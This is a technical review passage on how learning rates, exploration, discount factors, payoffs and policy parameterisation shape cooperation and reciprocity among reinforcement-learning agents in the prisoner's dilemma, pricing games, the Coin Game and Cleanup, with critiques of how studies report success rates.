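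Pessimistic starts still led to lower cooperation rates after a million rounds, even though at α = 0.01 an entry retains less than 1% of its original value after about 460 updates. This may be because agents rarely update the entries for actions they avoid. Schaefer extended selected games to five million rounds and found similar results, but those games had optimistic starts, so they do not show whether pessimistic learners would eventually cooperate as often.

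### When exploration matters more than other settings

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used and trained one deep Q-network, which received only the previous moves of the agent and its neighbours. The reward was 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + D for defecting against a cooperator, and −D for cooperating with a defector, with D between 0.10 and 0.40.

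The agents explored by choosing actions with probabilities that depended on each action's estimated value. A temperature setting controlled how random these choices were. It fell steadily over 95,000 training steps, and Weng and Lee measured exploration by its average over the first half of training. After training, they turned learning off, fixed the temperature at 0.10 and recorded the share of cooperative moves over 5,000 steps, averaging the results over 30 seeds.

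More exploration during training led to less cooperation afterwards, and the loss was greatest when defection paid well. Weng and Lee then held D at 0.25 and changed five other settings to see whether any would prevent the decline:

- the size of the network's hidden layer
- the replay buffer, which stores past experience for training
- the discount factor
- the loss function, which measures the network's prediction errors
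- the optimiser, which turns those errors into weight changes

None of these changes restored the cooperation that the agents had lost to exploration. When exploration was low, larger networks and larger replay buffers produced more cooperation. The RMSprop optimiser produced little cooperation at any level of exploration. The downward trend was robust to these settings, although the amount of cooperation varied with them. A study that varied only the optimiser would have found that it affected cooperation at low exploration but not at high exploration.

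In their discussion, Weng and Lee also list the learning rate among the settings that made no difference, but it is not one of the five settings they report varying. This matters because Schaefer found that the learning rate strongly affects how much exploration Q-learners can tolerate.

Changing what the agents observe had a larger effect. When they also observed the current temperature and a measure of training progress, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased instead of falling. Weng and Lee conclude that, without these inputs, agents could not distinguish a neighbour's defection due to early exploration from one due to a settled strategy. Cooperation also depended on how the agents were connected. It was almost the same on a grid and on random networks with four neighbours per agent, but it stayed low at every exploration level on a small-world network, where some connections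 link distant agents.

These results do not establish reciprocity, because Weng and Lee measured cooperation rates without testing how a trained agent responds to a defecting neighbour. Since the rates are averaged over seeds, a lower rate could mean that every run cooperates a little less or that cooperation collapses in more runs. Weng and Lee describe one further test as having no exploration, but they set its temperature to 1. Under their formula, this makes the agents' choices more random than the usual temperature of 0.10 does, so the test does not separate the learned policy from random moves.

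### Pricing games and the test for punishment

Economists study a similar dilemma in which two firms use algorithms to repeatedly set prices for competing products. The firms' combined profit is highest when both charge high prices (mutual cooperation), but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other (defection). If the algorithms learn to keep prices high, economists call this algorithmic collusion.

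High prices alone do not show that the firms reciprocate. A firm might charge a high price whatever its rival does, or it might not have discovered that undercutting pays. Researchers can check by forcing one trained firm to cut its price, then letting both firms follow their learned strategies and comparing that firm's profits with what it would have earned without the cut.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) applied this test to two Q-learners that sold the same product. Demand was randomly low or high in each round, and both learners saw the demand level before setting their prices. Ye ran 1,000 simulations per setting. In the main experiments, the learning rate was 0.15, and the exploration rate started at 100% and fell to about 2% after a million rounds.

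Ye reports that collusion occurred and the main pricing patterns remained stable across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. The patterns were also similar when the Q-tables started at zero. But the discount factor changed both the pattern and the result of the punishment test.

At a discount factor of 0.96, the most common pattern was a single high price that both firms charged at both levels of demand. It appeared in 49% of runs and earned the firms 81% of the highest joint profit possible. Ye forced one firm to undercut by the smallest possible step. The rival responded with low prices, and the pair took between seven and eight rounds on average to return to the old price. Over this period, the firm that undercut earned 81% of its normal profit if demand was low at the time of the cut and 91% if it was high. The learned strategies in these runs therefore discouraged defection,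 since undercutting paid off in only 17% of cases when demand was low and 31% when it was high.

At a discount factor of 0.76, the firms most often charged more when demand was low than when it was high. This pattern earned 40% of the highest shared profit, still above the competitive level, but undercutting was profitable about 55% of the time. Ye concludes that the pattern fails the punishment test. Both patterns would have counted as collusion in a sweep that checked only whether profits exceeded the competitive level.

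The agents' memory also mattered, though researchers seldom vary it in sweeps. Ye's firms normally remembered the last prices but not the demand level at which they had set them. When Ye added that demand level to their memory and made exploration decline more slowly, the single-price pattern, which had been stable across learning and exploration rates, fell to 2.3% of runs. In 57.3% of runs, the firms now charged more when demand was high.

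### Firms with different settings

Ye gave both firms identical algorithms. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, argue that this assumption accounts for much of the collusion in earlier studies, and that independent firms have no reason to choose the same settings. They trained two Q-learners in a pricing game and varied how quickly one reduced its exploration while keeping the other's rate fixed.

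The firm that explored for longer earned more, because it could keep learning after its rival's strategy was fixed and then exploit that strategy. Grondin and colleagues conclude that it is difficult for both firms to earn profits above the competitive level unless their exploration settings match. A sweep that always changes both firms' settings together cannot detect this problem. Ye's robustness result is compatible with this one, because collusion can survive at many shared settings and still fail when the settings differ.

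They also questioned the usual evidence for punishment. They first repeated the standard test, averaging over 80 runs with matched settings, and found the familiar response: after one firm cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices gradually returned to the old level. They then forced one firm to raise its price instead. Its rival again lowered its price, although it could have gained customers by keeping its price unchanged. When they held one firm's price permanently just above the competitive level, the other firm reduced its price too little and lost most of the market.

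Grondin and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to return to their usual prices rather than to punish defectors. This weakens the case for reciprocity in their matched agents, since a reciprocator should respond differently to a price cut and a price rise. It does not contradict Ye's finding that undercutting usually costs money, because a firm can lose from a rival's low prices whatever triggered them. But Ye tested only price cuts, so the study leaves open whether those agents would have responded to a price rise in the same way.

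The same researchers also trained Q-learners on the prisoner's dilemma with LOLA's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied how quickly exploration declined and averaged 20 runs from random starting tables. They report that the agents learned to cooperate, but went through much longer periods of low reward when exploration declined more slowly. With one faster decline, the agents did not settle on a single outcome, but they earned about 17% more total reward over a million rounds than agents that reached full cooperation later. The ranking of settings therefore depends on whether researchers count rewards during training or only the final behaviour.

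### Choosing the settings as a strategic decision

If different settings favour one firm over another, each firm has a reason to choose its settings carefully. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a game. Two designers each pick a learning rate, a constant exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner, and each designer's payoff is its learner's average profit over 40,000 rounds. Each setting has ten possible values, so a designer has 1,000 options and there are a million possible pairs. Carissimo and colleagues simulated each pair 40 times.

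Carissimo and colleagues found only one equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither designer could gain by changing alone. In that equilibrium, both designers choose the same settings, and prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. In every highly collusive pair, at least one designer could do better by switching to other settings. They conclude that high prices require the designers to coordinate their choices. They also point to earlier work in which collusion broke down when pricing agents met rivals from other training runs.

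All the most collusive pairs on Carissimo and colleagues' grid have different settings for the two firms, whereas Grondin and colleagues found that collusion depends on equal settings. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Grondin and colleagues changed only how fast exploration declined and measured profits after training. Carissimo and colleagues varied three settings, kept exploration constant and counted profits during learning, when exploration reduces them. Some of their best results were also probably lucky, because they were the highest of a million averages, each over 40 runs. Both studies still imply that high joint profits depend on the combination of the two firms' settings. The comparison between designers uses average profits, which cannot show whether either algorithm punishes undercutting.

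Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, reaches a more favourable result by letting each player choose a fixed bonus to add to the estimated value of one action. The bonus can make the player's algorithm more inclined to cooperate, and each player picks the bonus that earns it the most. Players do not choose their learning or exploration rates. Ordinary Q-learners can remain stuck in mutual defection for a long time, and a bonus for cooperation makes these periods shorter and less frequent. Compte finds that this benefit can be large enough for self-interested players to choose the bonus.

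The bonus cannot be too large, because an ordinary Q-learner would learn to exploit a player who always cooperates. Compte's learners also have no memory of the previous round, so they cannot follow tit-for-tat or Pavlov even when they cooperate most of the time. They respond to a partner's defection only as lower rewards gradually change their estimates.

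## Parameter sweeps with opponent-shaping learners

The claim that LOLA leads agents to reciprocate rests mainly on an experiment in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), with 50 runs per method. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of independent learners, using exact gradients in one version of each method and gradients estimated from sampled games in the other.

| Method | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Average payoff per round | Standard deviation |
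|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.14 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 0.19 |
| Independent learning | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 0.34 |

The tit-for-tat percentages cannot be success rates across runs, because each of the 50 runs counts for 2% and 81.0% would be 40 and a half runs. Foerster and colleagues describe the figure as the probability of agents playing tit-for-tat and do not say how they calculated it. The percentages for independent learners also don't fit their payoffs. If a fifth of these pairs had reciprocated and the rest had defected, the average payoff would have been about −1.8. With exact gradients, a single cooperating pair among 50 would produce both the average and the standard deviation in the table.

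The payoffs are therefore a better guide. If every LOLA pair had ended in either full cooperation or full defection, the averages would mean that 47 of 50 pairs cooperated with exact gradients and about 42 with sampled ones. Plots of the final policies show that most of the exact-gradient agents had learned tit-for-tat rather than unconditional cooperation. LOLA clearly did better than independent learning here, but Foerster and colleagues did not report a sweep over learning rates or look-ahead rates, and each policy had only five probabilities.

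### How the storage of a policy changes a LOLA update

Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA's outcome depends on the policy's parameterisation, the way an agent's stored numbers determine its behaviour. In the simplest case, the agent stores a table of five numbers, each the log-odds of cooperating in one situation. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of cooperating, and higher values mean a higher chance.

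Zhao and colleagues then multiplied the five stored numbers by a matrix Q to get the log-odds of cooperating in each situation. Raising the number for CD (the agent cooperated and its opponent defected) by 1 now also lowered the log-odds in each of the other four situations by 2. The matrix has an inverse, so the agent could still represent every policy it could before. Yet LOLA never learned tit-for-tat with this transformed table.

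A short calculation with their matrix shows how this can happen. Let g be the change in the five log-odds that a gradient step would make with the ordinary table. With the transformed table, the same step changes them by

Q Qᵀ g.

The factor Qᵀ comes from the chain rule and converts the gradient for the log-odds into a gradient for the stored numbers. Q then converts the resulting change in the stored numbers back into a change in log-odds. Suppose g lowers all five log-odds by 1, which is a step towards always defecting. The transformed agent instead lowers four of them by 15 and raises the one for CD by 7. A smaller learning rate would shrink these changes but keep their signs.

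LOLA's final policies with the transformed table had the same pattern. In games with LOLA's usual payoffs, the agents cooperated with probability 0.96 after CD and 0.00 in every other situation, so two such agents defect from the opening round onward.

In a neural network, each weight can affect the log-odds in several situations, so the network's derivatives play the role of Q. These derivatives depend on the current weights, and the seed determines the starting weights. Two networks that behave identically can therefore behave differently after a single LOLA update.

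LOLA also predicts the opponent's next learning step from the opponent's parameters, so the prediction depends on how the opponent parameterizes its policy. An agent that sees only its opponent's moves has to guess the parameterization, and different guesses can produce different updates.

### POLA's penalty on changes in behaviour

A gradient step with learning rate λ leads to the parameters that minimise a linear approximation of the loss plus 1/(2λ) times the squared distance between the old and new parameters. In POLA (Proximal LOLA), Zhao and colleagues replaced the distance term, which penalises changes to the parameters, with a penalty D on changes to the policy's action probabilities.

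In the ideal version, agent 1 considers many candidate policies x. For each one, it predicts that the opponent will switch to the policy y that minimises

L₂(x, y) + β_in · D(θ₂, y).

Agent 1 then chooses the x that minimises

L₁(x, y(x)) + β_out · D(θ₁, x),

where y(x) is the predicted reply to x, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the current policies. The constants β_in and β_out set the strength of the penalties. A larger value leads to a smaller change in behaviour, much as a lower learning rate would.

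Both expressions depend only on how the agents behave, so if two networks produce the same probabilities, the ideal update gives them the same new probabilities, even if their weights differ. Zhao and colleagues proved this assuming that each minimisation has a unique solution. They also showed that LOLA approximates POLA by using linear approximations of both losses and penalising changes in parameters.

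Finding the exact minimum is usually infeasible, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it in their experiments. For the IPD with one step of memory, they used outer POLA, which repeats small gradient steps on agent 1's optimization problem until the policy stops changing. It predicts the opponent's reply with one ordinary gradient step, as LOLA does. That prediction still depends on how the opponent parameterizes its policy, so outer POLA only partly removes this dependence.

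### Results with one step of memory

Zhao and colleagues ran each method 20 times per setting and applied the tit-for-tat test described earlier, which requires a high joint reward and a limited probability of cooperating after a defection.

The payoffs vary with a cooperation factor f. Each cooperator gives up 1 and adds f to a pot, which the two players share equally. The game is a social dilemma when f is between 1 and 2, and f = 1.33 (exactly 4/3) gives LOLA's usual payoffs after rescaling. The table shows the average probability of cooperating at this value.

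| Method | Policy storage | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Transformed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Outer POLA | Table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA | Transformed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Outer POLA | Neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

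LOLA with an ordinary tabular policy learned tit-for-tat almost exactly. With a neural network, its average probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation fell to 0.41, compared with 0.99 for outer POLA.

These are averages over 20 runs and both agents, so they do not show how many runs succeeded. But the average of 0.15 for the opening round suggests that few LOLA networks sustained cooperation. They cooperated after mutual defection with a probability of 0.03, so a pair that opened with mutual defection usually kept defecting.

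The outer POLA networks were lenient. If their partner defected during mutual cooperation, their probability of cooperating fell from 0.99 to 0.45. This drop of 0.54 is only slightly above the 0.52 needed to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner. Because 0.54 is an average, the drop may have been below 0.52 in some runs.

These figures all come from the best settings Zhao and colleagues found for each method. For LOLA, they raised or lowered the learning rate and the look-ahead rate until the results stopped improving. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore less likely to explain LOLA's poor result with networks, although such a search can still miss a good combination of the two rates.

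The payoffs also had a large effect on LOLA with neural networks. For each value of f, the next table adds the margin that makes cooperation worthwhile, (2 − f)/(γf), calculated here with γ = 0.96.

| Cooperation factor f | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin needed | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| LOLA network: cooperation after CC | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
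| Outer POLA network: cooperation after CC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The payoffs usually used to test LOLA lie in the range where its results with networks change fastest as f varies. An experimenter might conclude that LOLA works well with networks after testing only f = 1.6, or that it fails completely after testing only f = 1.25. This pattern fits the incentives, because when f is high, cooperation is worthwhile even if the partner's behaviour depends less on the agent's own.

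To test which agent's parameterisation matters more, Zhao and colleagues also had agents store their own policies in ordinary tables and varied only how they stored their models of the opponent. With a neural network as the opponent model, LOLA agents still learned tit-for-tat, cooperating with probability 1.00 after CC and 0.03 after CD. LOLA's trouble with networks therefore seems to come mainly from how the agent stores its own policy. But with a transformed table as the opponent model, LOLA's probability of cooperating after CC fell to 0.23, while that of a version of POLA stayed at 1.00.

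### Results with a memory of the whole game

A table of five numbers is enough for an agent with one step of memory. Zhao and colleagues next used recurrent neural networks, which carry information from round to round, so that an agent could respond to the entire history of the game. They set f to 1.33 and trained each method with ten seeds. The agents estimated their gradients from batches of 2,000 games of 50 rounds each.

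LOLA pairs often learned to always defect, while POLA pairs almost always cooperated. POLA agents also defected with high probability against a program that always defects. The results were similar when POLA agents had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves. Zhao and colleagues published averages with 95% confidence intervals but did not publish the number of seeds that succeeded.

Trying eight look-ahead rates for LOLA, from 0.005 to 0.2, and a few other learning rates did not make it reciprocate more consistently. POLA was tuned less thoroughly in this game, so extra tuning does not explain its advantage over LOLA.

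POLA's results were sensitive to β_in and to the learning rate for the opponent's predicted reply, while changing β_out from 100 to 30 or 200 made little difference. POLA predicted the reply in two gradient steps. Zhao and colleagues expected more steps to reduce the sensitivity, but each extra step uses memory and forces the agents to learn from smaller batches of games.

POLA pairs cooperated more than LOLA pairs in the Coin Game. But POLA learned to reciprocate much less consistently when it reused the same sampled games for several of the agent's own steps to save computation. Knowing that a study used POLA is therefore not enough to tell how reliable its training was. Each seed took eight to ten hours on a graphics processor, so a broad sweep takes a lot of computing time.

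### A sweep of 640 LOLA runs

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) tested LOLA over a much wider range of settings, but in a one-round game, where agents cannot reward or punish earlier moves. Each agent instead sees a noisy measure of how different the two agents' policies are. An agent that cooperates only with similar opponents gives its opponent a reason to remain similar. The experiment therefore tests how reliably LOLA finds conditional cooperation, not whether it finds reciprocity over time.

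Cooperation was also hard to discover by chance. Each agent's move was a whole function produced by a neural network, and the move was more cooperative the closer that function was to a particular target function. Each player's loss was 1 if both cooperated fully and 5 if both defected.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested 128 combinations of look-ahead rate, learning rate and version of the LOLA update (exact or first-order). They trained five pairs of players with each combination, for 30,000 LOLA steps per pair. They counted a pair as successful if both players' losses were below 5 at the end, so even slight cooperation was enough.

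Only six of the 128 settings succeeded in at least three of their five runs. Oesterheld and colleagues then ran each of the six another 20 times. In the table, a success is stable if both losses stayed below 5 throughout the last 5,000 steps. The other successes met this condition only for the last 50 steps.

| Look-ahead rate | Learning rate | LOLA version | Successes in 20 new runs | Stable successes | Average loss in successful runs |
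|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0003 | Exact | 6 | 5 | 4.52 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Exact | 1 | 1 | 4.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | Exact | 12 | 5 | 3.58 |
| 0.0003 | 0.003 | First-order | 10 | 3 | 4.30 |
| 0.0003 | 0.003 | Exact | 7 | 4 | 4.51 |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | First-order | 5 | 4 | 4.34 |

In total, 41 of the 120 new runs succeeded (34%), and 22 of them were stable (18%). Most successes were modest, with average losses corresponding to 8% to 36% of the possible improvement from mutual defection to full cooperation.

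The result could depend on the seed even at a setting that produced one of the clearest successes. When the look-ahead rate and learning rate were both 0.001, one of five pairs learned to cooperate and largely kept cooperating in later training. The other four never cooperated lastingly. In one of them, the losses fell to 4.99 and 4.93 by the end of LOLA training, but this slight gain disappeared as soon as the training method changed.

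The stopping time also mattered, because losses often changed sharply from one step to the next, even in successful runs. At times both players did much worse than they would have by defecting. A run that counted as a success after 30,000 steps might have been counted a failure if it had been stopped somewhat earlier.

After the LOLA phase, Oesterheld and colleagues continued training with a simpler method, in which the agents took turns improving their own reward against the other's current policy. Two settings succeeded in at least three of five runs at the end of this second phase. Both used a look-ahead rate of 0.0003 and a learning rate of 0.003, one with the first-order update and one with the exact update. In 20 further runs each, they succeeded 13 and 12 times. Most of these successful pairs had not been cooperating steadily at the end of the LOLA phase, so LOLA alone cannot account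 for the final result.

Oesterheld and colleagues also pretrained agents to do well against copies of themselves and against randomly generated opponents. After these agents went through the simpler training, 26 of 28 pairs partly cooperated. Lasting cooperation was therefore possible in this game, so the game's difficulty alone does not explain LOLA's low success rate.

### Why the best settings looked better than they were

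Each of the six settings had succeeded in at least 60% of its first five runs, but together they succeeded in only 34% of the new ones. A setting can score well over five runs because its true success rate is high or because its seeds were lucky. Choosing the settings with the highest scores favours lucky seeds, and a drop should be expected because that luck does not carry over to new runs.

Chance alone could produce about as many apparently successful settings as Oesterheld and colleagues found. If all 128 settings had a true success rate of 20%, each would have a 5.8% chance of succeeding in at least three of five runs, and about seven would do so on average. An experimenter who looked only at those seven would estimate their success rate at 60% or more, at least three times the true rate.

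The reruns show that the settings did differ, however. If all six had the same true success rate, a spread as wide as 1 to 12 successes would have a probability of only about 1 in 200, according to a chi-squared test. Five seeds were enough to find some better settings but not to identify them reliably, since the setting that succeeded in 1 of 20 new runs had passed the same initial screen as the one that succeeded in 12.

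More seeds reduce the overstatement but do not remove it. Suppose an experimenter tries ten settings, each with a true success rate of 50%, and reports the best result. That result will average 83% with five runs per setting, and still 67% with 20. The experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing a setting and then estimating its success rate from new seeds only, as Oesterheld and colleagues did.

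The same caution applies to the success rates that Zhao and colleagues reported for their best settings. Luck probably doesn't explain their clearest results, though, because tabular LOLA passed the tit-for-tat test in all 20 runs at every cooperation factor above 1.

### The effect of the look-ahead rate

The look-ahead rate η determines how strongly a LOLA agent tries to influence its opponent's learning. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods in the IPD at look-ahead rates of 0.03 and 1.0. At 0.03, every method ended in mutual defection. This is unsurprising, because a LOLA agent becomes an independent learner as η approaches zero. At 1.0, LOLA found tit-for-tat, as did SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), a variant that Letcher and colleagues designed to converge more reliably.

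Willi and colleagues also tested their own method, COLA (Consistent LOLA). COLA trains a pair of update rules so that each correctly accounts for the other, rather than assuming that the opponent learns independently. At a look-ahead rate of 1.0, COLA agents learned a noisier strategy that resembled tit-for-tat and earned close to the best joint payoff.

COLA also converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA in several games, but Willi and colleagues proved this advantage only for a simple game with one parameter per player. In the IPD, COLA's update rules still did not predict each other accurately.

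In their formulas, the same number is both the look-ahead rate and the agent's own learning rate, so going from 0.03 to 1.0 changes both. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter fixed the learning rate δ at 1 and tried seven look-ahead rates from 0.1 to 100. At each rate, Hutter trained 100 pairs of agents for 1,000 steps in the one-round game mentioned earlier, where each agent can predict the other's move.

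At the lowest look-ahead rates (η), the agents learned to defect. Mutual cooperation was almost certain around η = 3 and became less reliable at much higher rates. The average final payoff was 29.8 at η = 3 and 23.9 at η = 30, where full cooperation yields 30 and mutual defection yields 10. When the game was the IPD, mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome for η between roughly 1 and 10. Cooperation may be less reliable at very high rates because a LOLA agent extrapolates from the opponent's current gradient, which poorly predicts the opponent's policy after a large step.

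The experiment does not show that the ratio of η to δ matters, although Hutter describes the unsuccessful rates as much smaller than δ. In LOLA's update, δ multiplies both the ordinary gradient and the term for influencing the opponent, so changing δ scales the whole step without changing the balance between them. The sweep by Oesterheld and colleagues also gives little support to the idea that success requires a fixed ratio. In the six settings they reran, η ranged from a tenth of the learning rate to ten times it, and each setting produced at least one success.

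Multiplying every payoff by ten strengthens the influence term relative to the ordinary gradient as much as multiplying η by ten does. A look-ahead rate that works with Hutter's payoffs of 0 to 40 may therefore be far too low for LOLA's original payoffs of −3 to 0. Researchers who copy a look-ahead rate from another study need to check that the payoffs have the same scale.

### The case for LOLA

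LOLA's defenders can reply that it is reliable in the setting where its designers made their main claim. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA with tabular policies and tuned rates reached tit-for-tat every time, a better result than the original study reported. They explain that if the agents start close to random and the look-ahead rate is high enough, LOLA always moves them towards cooperating only when the opponent has just cooperated. With a large learning rate, the agents quickly reach tit-for-tat.

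This result answers the objection that LOLA's success in the IPD came from lucky seeds. It does not show that tuning would make LOLA reliable elsewhere, because large learning rates no longer produced tit-for-tat when Zhao and colleagues used neural networks or the transformed table. That is a considerable limitation, since tabular policies are practical only in very small games.

Researchers have since developed COLA and POLA to correct weaknesses in LOLA, but neither method solves both of the problems they address. COLA corrects LOLA's assumption that the opponent treats the agent's policy as fixed, but its updates still depend on how the agents represent their policies. POLA reduces that dependence but keeps the assumption.

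Willi and colleagues proved that agents can move away from stable fixed points even when each correctly anticipates the other's update. Letcher and colleagues had suggested that LOLA agents sometimes do this because they make a false assumption about the other's update, so correcting that assumption helped less than some researchers had expected.

The evidence for POLA as a remedy is stronger because POLA outperformed LOLA with both tabular and recurrent policies when the parameterisation caused problems. But POLA's designers ran these comparisons themselves and used only ten seeds for the recurrent networks. Later attempts to reproduce LOLA and POLA are therefore an important check on how well the results hold in other researchers' code.

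## Training runs in larger games

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), cooperating takes a single move. In larger games, an agent has to learn a long sequence of moves before it can cooperate, and only a neural network can store its policy. Researchers often use two of these games, the Coin Game and Cleanup, to test whether agents still learn to reciprocate.

### The Coin Game and Cleanup

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a 3×3 grid that always holds one red or blue coin. A player who reaches the coin earns 1 point whatever its colour, but if it has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. If both players take every coin they can, each loses 2 points for about half of the coins the other takes, so both earn zero on average. If both take only coins of their own colour, they can earn up to 1/3 of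 a point per step.

In Cleanup, players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes more polluted. Cleaning the river takes time and earns nothing directly, so each player would prefer to pick apples while the others clean. In CleanUp-lite, a simplified version for two players, a player can also "zap" the other, who then cannot move, pick or clean for several steps.

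Most of Zhao and colleagues' IPD runs with one step of memory took minutes, but each Coin Game seed took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. One full POLA update of one agent used 600 batches of 2,000 simulated games, or 1.2 million games of 50 steps each. Schaefer used 100 runs per setting for Q-learners. At a day per run, that many Coin Game runs would take more than three months on one processor.

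Later methods train faster. Training took two hours in *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024), compared with eight hours for POLA, although LOQA used a faster processor. LOQA agents assume that the opponent favours actions with higher estimated values, and they try to change those values. Much of the reduction in training time comes from not having to differentiate through the opponent's learning steps.

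### How researchers test for reciprocity

Researchers can read a one-step strategy from its five probabilities. A network that plays the Coin Game responds to positions and past moves, so researchers have to infer its strategy by watching how it plays against partners with known behaviour.

Agents that trained together show evidence of reciprocity only if they mostly leave each other's coins alone but start taking both colours when their partner does.

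Zhao and colleagues tested both, using a scripted defector that takes the shortest path to every coin. The best possible score against it is about zero. POLA agents scored close to that, and they also earned nearly the maximum cooperative reward when they played each other.

LOLA agents took a smaller share of coins of their own colour. They quickly learned to always defect, and their training then became highly unstable, so their measured performance could depend on when training stopped. Zhao and colleagues tried eight look-ahead rates between 0.001 and 0.2 and several other learning rates, but none made LOLA reciprocate more consistently. They also corrected an error in the original LOLA code for the Coin Game, so their results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

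There is strong evidence that POLA has an advantage on average, but little information about individual runs. Zhao and colleagues plotted averages for the Coin Game without stating how many seeds they averaged over. A low average for LOLA could mean that every pair cooperated a little or that a few pairs cooperated fully.

Aghajohari and colleagues evaluated ten trained seeds each of LOQA, POLA and another method. LOQA agents earned about 0.30 per step when playing each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, they scored −0.05, close to POLA's −0.03. These scores are also averages, so a pair could have failed to cooperate without it being visible in the results.

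### A spread of rewards or a split between outcomes

Standard deviations can sometimes show whether an average combines distinct outcomes. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, added a planning agent that gives two learners extra rewards and punishments, which it chooses by anticipating their effect on the learners' next update. Baumann first tested the planning agent in simple games where each learner adjusted only its probability of cooperating.

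Two of the results have similar averages but very different standard deviations:

| Game and version of the planner | Average rate of mutual cooperation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, planner estimates the value of outcomes | 61.3% | 20.0 |
| Stag Hunt, planner can only move rewards between players | 69.2% | 45.3 |

In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is best for both players, but cooperating alone is worse than defecting. The runs very probably split between two outcomes, because the average and standard deviation in the table are exactly what would result if 70% of runs ended with 98.9% cooperation and 30% with none. In the prisoner's dilemma, a split between 0% and 99% cooperation with the reported average would give a standard deviation of about 48, more than twice the reported figure, so many of those runs must have ended in between.

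For the Coin Game, Baumann separately plotted five runs of 250,000 episodes, each with a different seed. Total rewards ended at least somewhat above zero in every run. Cooperation varied widely, with very little in some runs, and there was no clear division between successes and failures. Neither player learned to take only coins of its own colour in any run.

The outcomes were also unequal within pairs. In one run, a player scored far below zero, so it would have done better if both players had taken every coin. An average over the two players would have hidden this. Baumann suggests that the planner may have rewarded or punished players for taking coins of any colour, and concludes that the training process is brittle.

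The planner supplied the incentive to cooperate, so even the successful runs are not evidence of reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation reached 98.7% with the best version of the planner, but fell to 0.48% after Baumann switched the planner off and continued training.

### Uncertainty and past opponents

Training can also encourage agents to respond to their partners without a planner. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, made agents share random amounts of reward during training. The amounts changed from episode to episode, and each agent saw only a noisy estimate of them. An agent unsure whether its partner is a friend has to judge by the partner's behaviour. Each agent's noise level is drawn at random, up to a limit set by the hyperparameter σ_max. After training, the agents played the ordinary game,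 without sharing or noise.

Baker examined the method most closely in the IPD, comparing how often agents defected against a program that always defects and one that always cooperates. Selfish agents learned to always defect. Agents trained with uncertain preferences cooperated with each other and punished defectors. They learned to cooperate sooner when σ_max was higher, and their reciprocity was more stable with some uncertainty than with none.

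The form of the uncertainty mattered as much as its amount:

| Training condition | Result in the IPD |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own noise level and its own noisy estimates | Cooperation and clear punishment of defectors |
| Agents have the same noise level but different estimates | Cooperation, but weaker punishment |
| Agents have the same noise level and the same estimates | Mutual defection |

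In the standard set-up, each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version from the same training run. Baker found that this also made reciprocity much more stable. Aghajohari and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit in the Coin Game. When LOQA agents trained without stored earlier versions, they cooperated less with each other and were easier for a defector to exploit. Varied opponents may help because two agents that always cooperate give each other no practice in responding to defection.

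Baker reports averages over ten runs with 90% intervals, but one comparison classifies individual policies. A policy counted as reciprocal if, over ten rounds, it defected at least once more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Tit-for-tat would defect nine more times. With Baker's payoffs, a partner gains from cooperating only if doing so raises the agent's probability of cooperating by more than 0.56, whereas one extra defection in ten rounds corresponds to a difference of about 0.1. A policy can therefore count as reciprocal even if it punishes defection far too little to deter it.

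In a three-player version of the game, Baker let an agent play first with a cooperative partner, then observed whether it treated that partner better than a known defector. The results varied between seeds, and in some the agent cooperated with the partner up to 60% more often than with the defector. Agents learned to treat the two differently only when they trained with uncertainty and often met past versions of agents.

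In Cleanup, and in a related game about overharvesting apples, Baker's method produced much higher collective rewards than selfish training. Uncertainty made no important difference, which seems to conflict with the IPD results. However, collective reward does not measure whether agents punish defectors. The IPD agents with equal noise levels also cooperated well with each other, but they often kept cooperating with a defector. The Cleanup agents could have had the same weakness.

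### Learning-aware agents in Cleanup

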